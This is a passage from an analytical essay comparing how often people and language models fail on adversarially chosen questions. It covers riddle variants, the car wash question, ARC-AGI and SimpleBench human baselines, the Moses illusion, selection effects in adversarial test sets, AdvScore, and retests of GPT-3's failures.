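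The prediction holds only if the later questions come from the same source as the first 1,000 and each question's failure rate is measured accurately. With only a few runs per question, the highest measured rate is probably due in part to chance. An adaptive search deliberately breaks the first condition, because it bases each new question on what has already worked. If its revisions help, it should find questions with high failure rates sooner than the curve predicts.

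### Software compared with people

Software can write these questions cheaply. Brown and colleagues report that about 50 successful questions took one million tokens of input and 10,000 of output. Tokens are the pieces of words by which providers charge. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each question cost about six cents. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to about $38 for each question the models failed, although several models had to fail each of those questions.

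Most of the cost is in checking. If an expert who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on each question, the check costs $5, or about 80 times as much as the writing. Automated searches can avoid this expense by using a model as the checker, but the failures they find are then unconfirmed. Brown and colleagues describe their question sets as noisy compared with standard ones. Where a simple rule can detect an error, as in the forecasting test, software can check reliably.

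Automated searches have had mixed success in finding varied failures. Brown and colleagues obtained hundreds of descriptions of weaknesses, while an earlier automated method had produced eight. But searches tend to return to what worked before. In one of Brown and colleagues' forecasting searches, the shares of questions about sports and about politics and economics fell as the search went on, while technology and AI remained common. The SaliTrap search needed a list of past questions and four filters to limit repetition, and all of its questions were developed from examples that people had written.

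Failures found by software need human checking at least as much as those found by Adversarial NLI's paid writers. People rejected 52% of R1's apparent failures on math problems with added text and about 49% of the apparent failures in Adversarial NLI. But the tasks are very different, and the math figure is based on only 114 questions.

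## How often do people get the same questions wrong?

Studies that put the same questions to people and models suggest that people do worse than those who publish chatbot failures tend to assume. Between 16% and 29% of people's answers were wrong on the car wash question, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and riddles without a trick. Most models did worse, but the best recent ones match or beat the average person.

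### Riddles with the trick removed

In one riddle, a cowboy comes into town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, since Monday comes three days after Friday.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and made a copy of each with a few words changed to remove the trick. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The researchers also gave 100 people three riddles and three copies each. The table shows the results for five of the models, along with the share of riddles that each could recite almost word for word:

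| | Right on riddles | Right on copies | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Someone who tries these copies at random needs about two attempts to get a wrong answer from the average model, five from a person and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the only model to beat people on the copies, but there were just 30, so its lead could be due to chance.

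These figures come from a lenient scoring rule, which accepts any answer that makes sense. In Fascendini and colleagues' version of the cowboy copy, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The rule accepts the explanation that his horse is called Sunday, because he could still have left on a Monday. In another copy, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each. The right answer is four people. The original riddle has three fish, and its answer is a grandfather, a father and a son. That answer doesn't fit the copy, because one fish would be left over.

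Under a stricter rule that accepts only the intended answer, people's accuracy falls to 36.7% on the riddles and 77.4% on the copies. The models' accuracy is still much lower on the copies than on the riddles under this rule. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers, and a person who independently graded 240 of them mostly gave the same grades.

Fascendini and colleagues tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. The closer a model came to reciting a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its copy. This supports the view that models often recall the famous answer without checking that it still fits. But a model can memorise a riddle and still solve its copy. Gemini 3.1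 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recite equally many riddles, yet Gemini's accuracy fell by only 10 points on the copies, while Claude's fell by 63.

People made the opposite mistake from the models. They took the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to the riddles, while the models answered as if there were a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to the copies. People did adapt to the question, answering as if there were a trick for 63% of riddles and only 12% of copies, compared with 83% and 50% for the models. A habit of taking everything literally therefore doesn't explain people's scores, though it would produce a similar pattern.

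The comparison on the original riddles favours the models, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight answers from people who already knew the question but kept the models' answers to riddles that the models could recite. The copies were new to both people and models, but the conditions still differed. People had no time limit and saw riddles and copies in the same session, so they could notice that some questions had no trick. The models got each question separately and were told to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation.

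Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used thinking mode. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 and left the other eight models on their default settings. Thinking mode would probably have reduced the models' failures on the riddles and narrowed the gap. In the similar test by Malek and colleagues, accuracy fell much less for o3, which reasons before answering, than for GPT-4o.

### The car wash question

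Opper AI put the car wash question to people as well as to 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 10,000 people answered through Rapidata, a service that collects human feedback. The car wash was 50 metres away, as in the original question. People had to choose between "drive" and "walk", and 28.5% chose "walk".

The models did much worse, choosing "drive" in 106 of 530 runs (20%) when Opper AI asked each one ten times. Only seven models did better than the human average, and five of those, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time. Another 33 models were wrong every time. The test took place before April 2026, so it doesn't include the newest models.

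With 10,000 answers, chance could shift the human figure by only about one percentage point either way. Careless clicking is a bigger concern, because the post doesn't report what people earned or whether anyone checked their attention. Someone who clicks at random picks "walk" half the time, so if everyone who read the question chose "drive", 57% of the group would have had to click at random for 28.5% to pick "walk". Some people therefore probably read the question and still got it wrong, though possibly fewer than 28.5%.

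GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs, about the same rate as people. But GPT-5's answers varied between runs, while each person apparently answered only once, so the human result can't show whether individuals are consistent. Most people might always say "drive" and a minority always "walk", or many might switch between answers as GPT-5 did. Asking people again would not settle this well, since they would remember their first answer.

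With only two options, a solver can also be right for a bad reason. Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" in four of ten runs. The stated reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Wunderlich could spot this because the models had to give reasons with their answers. The people only pressed a button, so some of their right answers may have been accidental too.

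### Six human scores for one set of puzzles

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and their designers try to make each one unique so that nobody can prepare for it.

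For the second version of the test, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people in a conference room. Published accounts give at least six different human scores:

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded during testing, including on puzzles that the designers later dropped |
| 66% | Share of attempts that succeeded, apparently after the designers had selected the puzzles |
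| 75% | Average success rate per puzzle |
| 60% | Average human performance on the test's website, for an unclear set of puzzles |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average on the 120 puzzles used to rank models |
| 100% | Share of puzzles that at least two people solved at least partly |

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also gave the 66% figure in *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview, where he described it as the average person's score. In Chollet and colleagues' paper, 66% is the share of attempted grids that people solved, so someone who attempted 40 grids counts twice as much as someone who attempted 20. The website's figure is lower, at 60%, probably because the two averages cover different puzzles.

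The 53% estimate comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which also reports the website's 60%. It estimates from a chart that an average of about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to rank models. Nine or ten people attempted each puzzle on average, so the success rate is between 48% and 53%. The post suggests that the higher published averages include many easier practice puzzles. The paper supports this, because Chollet and colleagues put puzzles that most people solved easily into the practice set.

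When models overtook people depends on which human score is used. In May 2025, the best language models, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, scored 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as mostly noise. The forum post reports later scores of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, about level with the estimate of 53%, and 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think, above every human average in the table. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 had passed 90%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Someone who compares models only with the 100% figure would still conclude that people are ahead.

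### The average person and the best of several

The 100% figure follows from how Chollet and colleagues chose the puzzles, since they dropped any that fewer than two people had solved at least partly. Suppose that nine people attempt a puzzle and each has a chance $s$ of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

$$1-(1-s)^9-9s(1-s)^8.$$

If half of all people can solve a puzzle, its chance of passing is 98%. If only one person in nine can, the chance is still 26%. Some of the puzzles that passed may therefore be too hard for most people. The forum post makes this argument without the calculation, and adds that more than 300 of the tested puzzles did not pass. It also raises the possibility that some puzzles have several valid answers, so that people lost points for sensible solutions. Later model scores above 90% suggest few puzzles have this problem, because a model would have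 trouble guessing the intended answer so often.

The first version of the test gives a clearer example. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on that version's private puzzles and together solved all of them. Later, 1,729 people recruited online attempted the public puzzles. They averaged only 64% on the main public set, according to the forum post, even though Chollet and colleagues say these puzzles are generally easier than the private ones. Yet *H-ARC* (2024), the study of these online participants, found that for 98.8% of the public and practice puzzles combined, at least one of the roughly ten people assigned to the puzzle solved it.

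*H-ARC* presents this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any puzzle of this kind. That is a reasonable conclusion about what people can do, but it doesn't show how well any one person will perform. If every puzzle were equally hard and each person had a 64% chance of solving it, all ten people would fail on about one puzzle in 27,000. All ten failed on more than one in 100, so some puzzles must be much harder than average for people.

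Models also look far better when only the best of several counts. The eight models tested on BrainBench together produced at least one correct answer to 97 of the 100 questions, though the best model's accuracy was only 80%. In Opper AI's test, five models answered the car wash question correctly every time, so it would pass a rule requiring two solvers to succeed. Comparing a group of people with a single model therefore favours the people. Comparing the best of ten people with the best of ten models would be fairer, as would comparing two averages.

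Newer tests involve the same choice. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small video games and scores players by how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says people can solve all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Both can be true, because a player can finish a game and still lose points for taking too many actions.

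ARC-AGI-3 scores originally compared players with the second-best person tested on each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. In at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer match the baseline, however well they played afterwards.

### Everyday reasoning on SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Each has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the question writers wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for the models of the time, so part of the early gap between people and models came from how the questions were chosen.

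SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7% on its questions. An early version of SimpleBench's website had said that English-speaking people "can score 90%+". Models initially scored far lower, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and GPT-4o at 17.8%, barely better than guessing. By June 2026, the best model had nearly caught up with people. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko from that month reports 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 79.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

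The latest scores come from a less reliable source. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), published by a company that makes a web browser, describes the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September 2026:

| Solver | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |

Tabbit labels these figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original page. If the figures are right, the leading models have caught up with the human average, but it is too early to say they have overtaken it.

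The human sample is too small to show whether people do better or worse than the models. Tabbit reports that nine people each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for 225 answers in total. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would be about 79% to 89%, which includes every model's score in the table. The true uncertainty is larger, because a group of nine people can easily be better or worse than average. One person who scored 20 points above or below the rest would shift the average by about two points.

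These nine people may also not be typical. All were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and people without that background would probably do worse. The models received instructions to reason step by step and choose the most realistic answer, which may help on trick questions. A fair comparison would give people the same instructions.

### Who takes the test, and for what reward

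The effect of pay is hard to measure because none of these studies varied it while keeping the questions and the people the same. Participants in ARC-AGI-2 earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. People recruited online for the first version earned much less, with the forum post reporting $10 for attempting five puzzles and a possible $1 bonus. Yet they scored 64% on the main public set, while the better-paid group scored about 53% on the puzzles used to rank models.

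Chollet and colleagues designed the newer puzzles to be harder, which could explain the whole difference. But the forum post points out that paying per puzzle within a fixed time also rewards people for giving up on hard ones. People solved an average of about 16 grids per session, earning up to about $80 in bonuses, or roughly 90 cents a minute. Ten more minutes on a hard puzzle with an even chance of success would bring in only 25 cents a minute. People could therefore expect to earn more by moving on, even though staying would have given them a better chance of solving the hard puzzle.

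The counting rule lowered the human average further. Chollet and colleagues counted a puzzle as attempted if a person looked at it for more than five seconds, so skipping a hard puzzle after a brief look counted as getting it wrong. Unlike models, people had a reason to skip, because they could earn more on the next puzzle. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. The human score of 53% under these rules may be well below what the same people could have achieved with an hour for each puzzle.

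People varied considerably in speed and accuracy on the ARC-AGI-2 tests, but Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and occupation, technical experience or self-reported skill at mathematics and puzzles. Recruiting more programmers would therefore not necessarily have raised the average. The choice of people matters more directly when questions depend on knowledge, as with the French topics in Mosolova and Seddah's quiz comparison.

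The participants in the riddle study came from Princeton University's volunteer pool and received course credit or $10 for about half an hour. They sat in a quiet room, had no time limit and had to explain their answers, but still got almost one in five of the copies wrong. The car wash survey was much less careful, with two buttons and no explanation, and its error rate was 9 points higher. The questions also differed, so this doesn't show that the conditions caused the gap, but quick online surveys probably overstate how often attentive people fail.

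### Questions that nobody has tried on people

Several sets of supposedly easy questions have no measured human baseline, including BrainBench and SaliTrap, the set with the funnel of sand. Wu and colleagues required each SaliTrap task to be impossible according to common knowledge, but experts and language models decided what counted as that.

Such judgements are often too optimistic. Wunderlich wrote that any human instinctively knows to drive to the car wash, but said after the survey that he had expected far more people to answer correctly. SimpleBench's early estimate of 90% or more was also higher than the measured average.

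Without a human baseline, it can be impossible to tell whether a model does worse than people. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking mode on gave wrong answers in 19.7% of its runs on BrainBench. If people fail on those questions as often as they did on the riddle copies (19.5%), the model does about as well as they do. If they fail only 5% of the time, the model makes about four times as many errors.

People would have to do much worse on SaliTrap to match the models, since even the best model failed on 45% of the questions. That is possible, because the questions resemble school exercises, and people are used to doing the arithmetic in those without asking whether the story makes sense. A person who noticed that the sand would run out of the funnel but still calculated the number of trips would also fail.

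Cost explains only some of the missing baselines. Paying people to attempt ARC-AGI-2 cost roughly $100,000, estimated from the number of sessions and solved grids. But Fascendini and colleagues' 100 participants would have cost at most $1,000 if all of them had chosen money over course credit. If 100 people answered six questions each, they could provide six answers to each of BrainBench's 100 questions. Six answers would be too few to measure the difficulty of a single question, but all 600 would be enough to estimate the average human error rate to within a few percentage points.

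## Would people fail as easily if questions were selected against them?

A test made of questions that a model got wrong makes people look better than the model, even if both make errors equally often. Take 1,000 questions on which a model and a person each have a 10% chance of error, independently of each other. The model misses about 100 of them. The person misses only about 10 of those 100, because they are no harder for a person than the rest. Their scores depend on which questions go into the test:

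| Questions in the test | Model's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 100 that the model missed | 0% | 90% |
| The 100 that the person missed | 90% | 0% |

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that anyone could produce this selection effect with any model that makes errors, by building a test entirely from its mistakes. The riddle experiment produced a similar reversal, in which models did better than people on riddles that people wrote to trick people, but worse on the copies without a trick.

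### Luck and stable failures

The model's score of 0% may be partly bad luck. If the model has a 10% chance of missing each question on every run, the 100 questions it missed are no harder for it than the others, and on a second run it would score about 90% on them, level with the person. If the model always fails on those 100 questions, it will score 0% again.

Most models are probably somewhere in between. If $f(q)$ is again the chance that the model fails on question $q$, a question gets into the test with probability $f(q)$, and the model then fails on it again with the same probability. The expected error rate on the second run is therefore

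$$\frac{\text{mean of } f(q)^2}{\text{mean of } f(q)},$$

with both means taken over all 1,000 questions. For example, a model might always fail on 50 questions and have a 5% chance of failing on each of the other 950. It would miss about 97 questions on the first run and about 52 of those again on the second, for a score of 46%.

Repeated runs rule out failures due to chance, but they don't remove the rest of the selection effect. A model that always fails the same 100 of 1,000 questions scores 0% on those 100 in every run, but it does no worse overall than a person who always fails a different 100. To find out whether the model is worse, researchers also have to search for the questions the person fails.

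### Questions that defeat people

For decades, psychologists have been collecting questions that people get wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the results of 20 years of experiments on this "Moses illusion".

Erickson and Mattson ran the first of these in 1981. They showed people four such questions on a screen for five seconds each, and people overlooked the false detail 52.3% of the time. At that rate, it takes about two attempts to make a person fail. The rate was 35.8% in a later experiment with printed questions, and 26.5% when people had to judge statements instead of answering questions. All three experiments included a check of whether people knew the relevant facts.

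Other experiments in Büttner's list suggest that these failures are hard to prevent. In Reder and Kusbit (1991), people who studied or memorised the relevant facts beforehand still missed 31% of the false details, compared with 35% for people who had not. In a Dutch experiment from 1997, people only had to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. They missed 32.9% of the false details when told to balance speed and accuracy, and 18.3% when told to put accuracy first.

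Small changes in wording can make people fail far more often. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In the easiest version, about a bicycle crash, 93% noticed that survivors don't need burying. In one version about a plane crash, only 26% did. Someone who knew to use that plane-crash wording would need about 1.4 attempts on average to make a person fail, compared with 14 for the bicycle version.

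Selecting questions that people fail would exaggerate their failure rate, just as it does for models. Erickson and Mattson also replaced the right names with similar-sounding ones. People overlooked the change 0%, 0%, 1% and 53% of the time on the four questions, an average of 13.5%. A researcher who kept only the last question would report a failure rate about four times the average.

People also fail on questions without a false detail. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. This is one of three questions in the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. His 3,428 participants, many of them students at leading American universities, averaged 1.24 right answers out of three, so about 59% of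 their answers were wrong. A third got all three wrong.

Careless slips would produce many different wrong answers to the bat-and-ball question, so the popularity of "10 cents" points to a systematic error. Whether each person would repeat the error every time is less certain, because people may remember the question when they see it again.

Making people more careful can also make them less accurate on ordinary questions. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Yang and Wang found with Claude Haiku 5.5 that a hard-to-read font helped people notice a wrong name in a question, but lowered the share of right answers to a question with no false detail.

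These experiments show that people fail in predictable ways on simple questions, and that someone who already knows a method for causing these failures can produce them within a few attempts. They don't show how much searching it took to find those methods, so we can't use them to judge whether people or models are easier to defeat when the questioner starts without one.

### Test sets built against a model

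The selection effect also distorts comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four existing question sets to make them harder for a chosen model. Two sets were about whether one sentence follows from another, and two were about everyday situations.

The filter trained many simple classifiers to predict the answers from the adversary's internal representation of each question. It dropped the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few easy questions were left. Phang and colleagues used each of 18 models as the adversary in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

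Stronger adversaries generally made the questions harder for everyone. On one of the sentence sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. With scores so close together, a few answers could change a model's rank, and the ranking varied with the choice of adversary.

Filtering questions against a model hurt that model most. When the filter used the same base model as the model being tested, all but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking, and none moved up. Bad luck in a single training run can't explain this, because Phang and colleagues trained the copies they tested separately from the copies they used for filtering. Some failures therefore come from the base model and persist after further training.

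They found signs of the same effect in Adversarial NLI, whose writers wrote examples to fool RoBERTa in rounds two and three. On those rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, but a newly trained copy of RoBERTa scored clearly worse. Guessing takes no knowledge of the task, so a score below it cannot be a fair measure of RoBERTa's ability.

The filter also favoured questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the pairs that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many were ambiguous or mislabelled, the models' low scores overstate their real failures.

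These models were all small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most could not write out an answer as a chatbot does. The effect may be weaker for recent chatbots, because two of the models that the SaliTrap search targeted still outscored their predecessors.

Bowman and Dahl add that such tests favor models that differ from the adversary, even if they are no better. A new model that makes as many errors as the adversary, but on other questions, will do well on a test of the adversary's errors, because the test leaves out most of the questions the new model would miss. They were writing about competing models, but the argument applies even more to people, whose errors probably differ from a model's more than another model's do. Selecting for failures can also remove whole skills from a test if the adversary has mastered them.

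However, they see a place for adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that several systems fail on. People could be one of those systems. The same writers would get the same number of attempts against a model and against people, with the same checks on every question, and the organisers would compare attempts per verified failure. Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam used people to write and check questions, but never as targets.

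### Knowing the answer and giving it

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a wrong answer doesn't always mean missing knowledge. He separates what a person or machine knows (competence) from what it does on a particular test (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported objects fall. They may drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity.

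Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or choosing separate material for each. One of his examples of the third shows how selection can lead to a false conclusion. In a study of image recognition, people could identify an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy dropped suddenly. The machines' accuracy declined gradually, so the researchers concluded that people and machines recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing machines, the machines' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

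Some differences between people and machines remain after a fair comparison. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than guessing at classifying two shapes as the same or different, a task people find trivial. Firestone finds that none of his three corrections would explain the gap. These networks are much older than today's chatbots, so the example supports his method but provides little evidence about current models.

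Several failures of language models look like failures to use knowledge the models have. Claude Opus 5, for example, accepted impossible engineering designs but judged them correctly when asked directly about the limit that made them impossible. People make a similar error when they know that Noah built the ark but still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

But performance is what matters to someone who relies on the answer. If a model gives an engineer the wrong label for a beam, it does not help the engineer that the model would have answered another question correctly. The distinction therefore weakens claims that models lack common sense more than claims that they are unreliable.

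### Why a model may still be an easier target

People and models may still be different kinds of target. A model can answer thousands of questions in a row, and the earlier ones don't affect its answers unless they are still in the conversation. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, workers made the fixed model fail at about the same rate over 20 rounds. A person would soon become suspicious, and that might help a lot, since in the Dutch experiment telling people to put accuracy first cut their failures by almost half.

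This makes it easier to search for a model's failures, and a long search will probably find more of them. But it doesn't mean the model is more likely than a person to fail on any given question. An experimenter could remove much of the difference by putting each question to a new person, at greater expense.

Copies of a model also share its stable failures, so if one copy consistently gets a question wrong, other users' copies will too. People's errors vary more. In the car wash survey, 28.5% of people wrongly chose to walk, but in a vote among nine randomly chosen respondents, walking would win only about 8% of the time. In the same test, 33 of the 53 models were wrong in all ten runs, so a vote among copies of one of those models would probably still be wrong.

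But voting helps only when most people are right. On Erickson and Mattson's timed questions, people were wrong slightly more than half the time, so a vote would often have produced the wrong answer. Still, the strongest reason to treat people and models differently is that a stable failure in a widely used model can affect all its users at once, even if the model's average error rate is no higher than a person's.

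A third argument is that models fail on questions people find trivial. If so, users can't use their own sense of difficulty to predict when a model will be wrong, and they may not check answers to questions that look easy. But supporting this argument requires testing people on the same questions, because those who find a question trivial often overestimate how well others will do. People also fail on simple questions, and many get the bat-and-ball question wrong even though it takes only a line of algebra.

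### A score that includes people

Sung and colleagues developed AdvScore to measure whether a set of questions is harder for models than for people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. The chance that a test-taker with skill $\beta$ correctly answers a question with difficulty $\theta$ is

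$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\beta-\theta)}}.$$

A test-taker whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The value $\gamma$ measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With $\gamma = 2$, someone whose skill is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and someone one unit below has a 12% chance. With $\gamma$ near zero, everyone has about a 50% chance.

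The margin $\mu$ is again a skilled person's predicted chance minus a skilled model's. "Skilled" means the average skill of those who are above average in their own group. The discount $\delta$ is the average spread in the predicted chances of the best people, those more than one standard deviation above the human average. A third value, $\kappa$, rewards questions that separate test-takers well. Sung and colleagues define it with an integral that works out to $1-e^{-\gamma}$, so it lies between 0 and 1. The full score is

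$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa).$$

A positive score means that skilled people do better than skilled models. One question with a negative score asks which country has the world's largest desalination plant. Sung and colleagues give it a margin of −0.192, a discount of 0.147 and a $\kappa$ of 0.98:

$$\frac{-0.192}{1.147} \times 1.98 \approx -0.331.$$

They present the low score as a sign that the question is ambiguous, but the score is negative only because the margin is negative. Without the ambiguity discount, the score would be −0.380, so in this case the discount moved it closer to zero.

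The discount may also fail to penalize ambiguous questions. Sung and colleagues expect such questions to have a $\gamma$ near zero, which would give all the best people a predicted chance of about 50%. With so little spread, there is almost no discount. The score still ends up near zero because the margin is also near zero.

The paper reports AdvScore for four sets of questions. It introduces one of them, AdvQA, which has 182 trivia questions. These were drawn from 399 that five experienced trivia writers wrote while watching how several models answered, and editors and players helped remove the faulty ones. TrickMe also contains trivia questions written to defeat models. FM2 contains true-or-false claims, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that usually take two steps, such as naming the capital of the second-largest US state by area.

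| Question set | AdvScore | Margin $\mu$ | Discount $\delta$ | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

People therefore did better than models on only two of the four sets, although all four were meant to be adversarial. A high human score doesn't mean people find the questions easy. Every model missed an AdvQA question whose answer is Switzerland, but only a third of the people got it right.

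The score is less informative about single questions. If $\gamma$ is positive, the formula implies that whoever has more skill does better on every question, so the margin should have the same sign throughout a set. All AdvQA questions have positive scores, though one published example from FM2 breaks the pattern. This constraint on the sign may explain a result on Bamboogle. When asked for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, people were right 45% of the time and models 17%, yet the question scored −0.365. Sung and colleagues take this as evidence that raw success rates mislead, but the formula may be unable to give the correct sign to a question on which the generally weaker group does better.

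AdvScore doesn't remove the selection effect. AdvQA's writers were trying to defeat models, so its positive score shows only that people do better than models on those questions. People might not do better overall, and a set written to defeat people might not produce a smaller gap.

AdvScore depends on the models tested, so researchers can also use it to track how well a set of questions holds up against newer models. Sung and colleagues recalculated it for each year from 2020 to 2024 as they added newer models, from an early retrieval system to GPT-4 and Llama 3. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score declined least and was the highest in 2024.

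AdvQA's smaller decline may partly reflect its later date. Its writers competed in spring 2023, while TrickMe dates from 2019, so models had less time to improve on the weaknesses that AdvQA's writers found. But the writers worked against models such as DistilBERT and T5, which were much weaker than GPT-4, so the questions that GPT-4 still got wrong had stayed difficult through at least one large improvement in models. One of these questions asks for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for. A person answered "Putin", and GPT-4 answered "Russia".

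## Do the failures last when new models arrive?

People have argued about whether new models fix old failures since at least GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that continued whatever text a user typed. In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3's common sense by giving it the openings of short stories to continue. To a story in which somebody with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."

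*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 runs, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the prompts that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so we can't calculate how many attempts it took to find each failure.

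### Retesting GPT-3's failures

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6 (Alexander 2022, *My Bet*). It got four right and one wrong, and he gave half credit for its advice to a lawyer who was thinking of wearing a bathing suit to court. It also got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He also tried a similar example for each of those nine, to check that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's prompts to the training data. Alexander concluded that each deficiency Marcus pointed out disappeared in the next model, within a year or two.

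Davis and Marcus responded by running the whole set again:

| | Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-3, June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, say the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers but got some questions wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander had tested only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration.

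A retest of old failures can make progress look much larger than it is. Suppose an old model fails on 10% of questions. Its successor correctly answers 80% of the questions the old model failed but gets 5% of the others wrong. The new error rate is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 6.5\%$, so someone who asks questions at random needs about 15 attempts on average to find a failure, up from 10.

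Some of the old failures were also inconsistent. Marcus and Davis had run most prompts at two settings, one of which added randomness. Alexander's newer version got four prompts right, but the 2020 model had already got two of them right at one of the two settings. Those two were about a table too wide for a doorway and stirring lemonade with a cigarette. The grape juice prompt is better evidence of a change, because the 2020 model had failed it in all four runs.

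### What each side predicted

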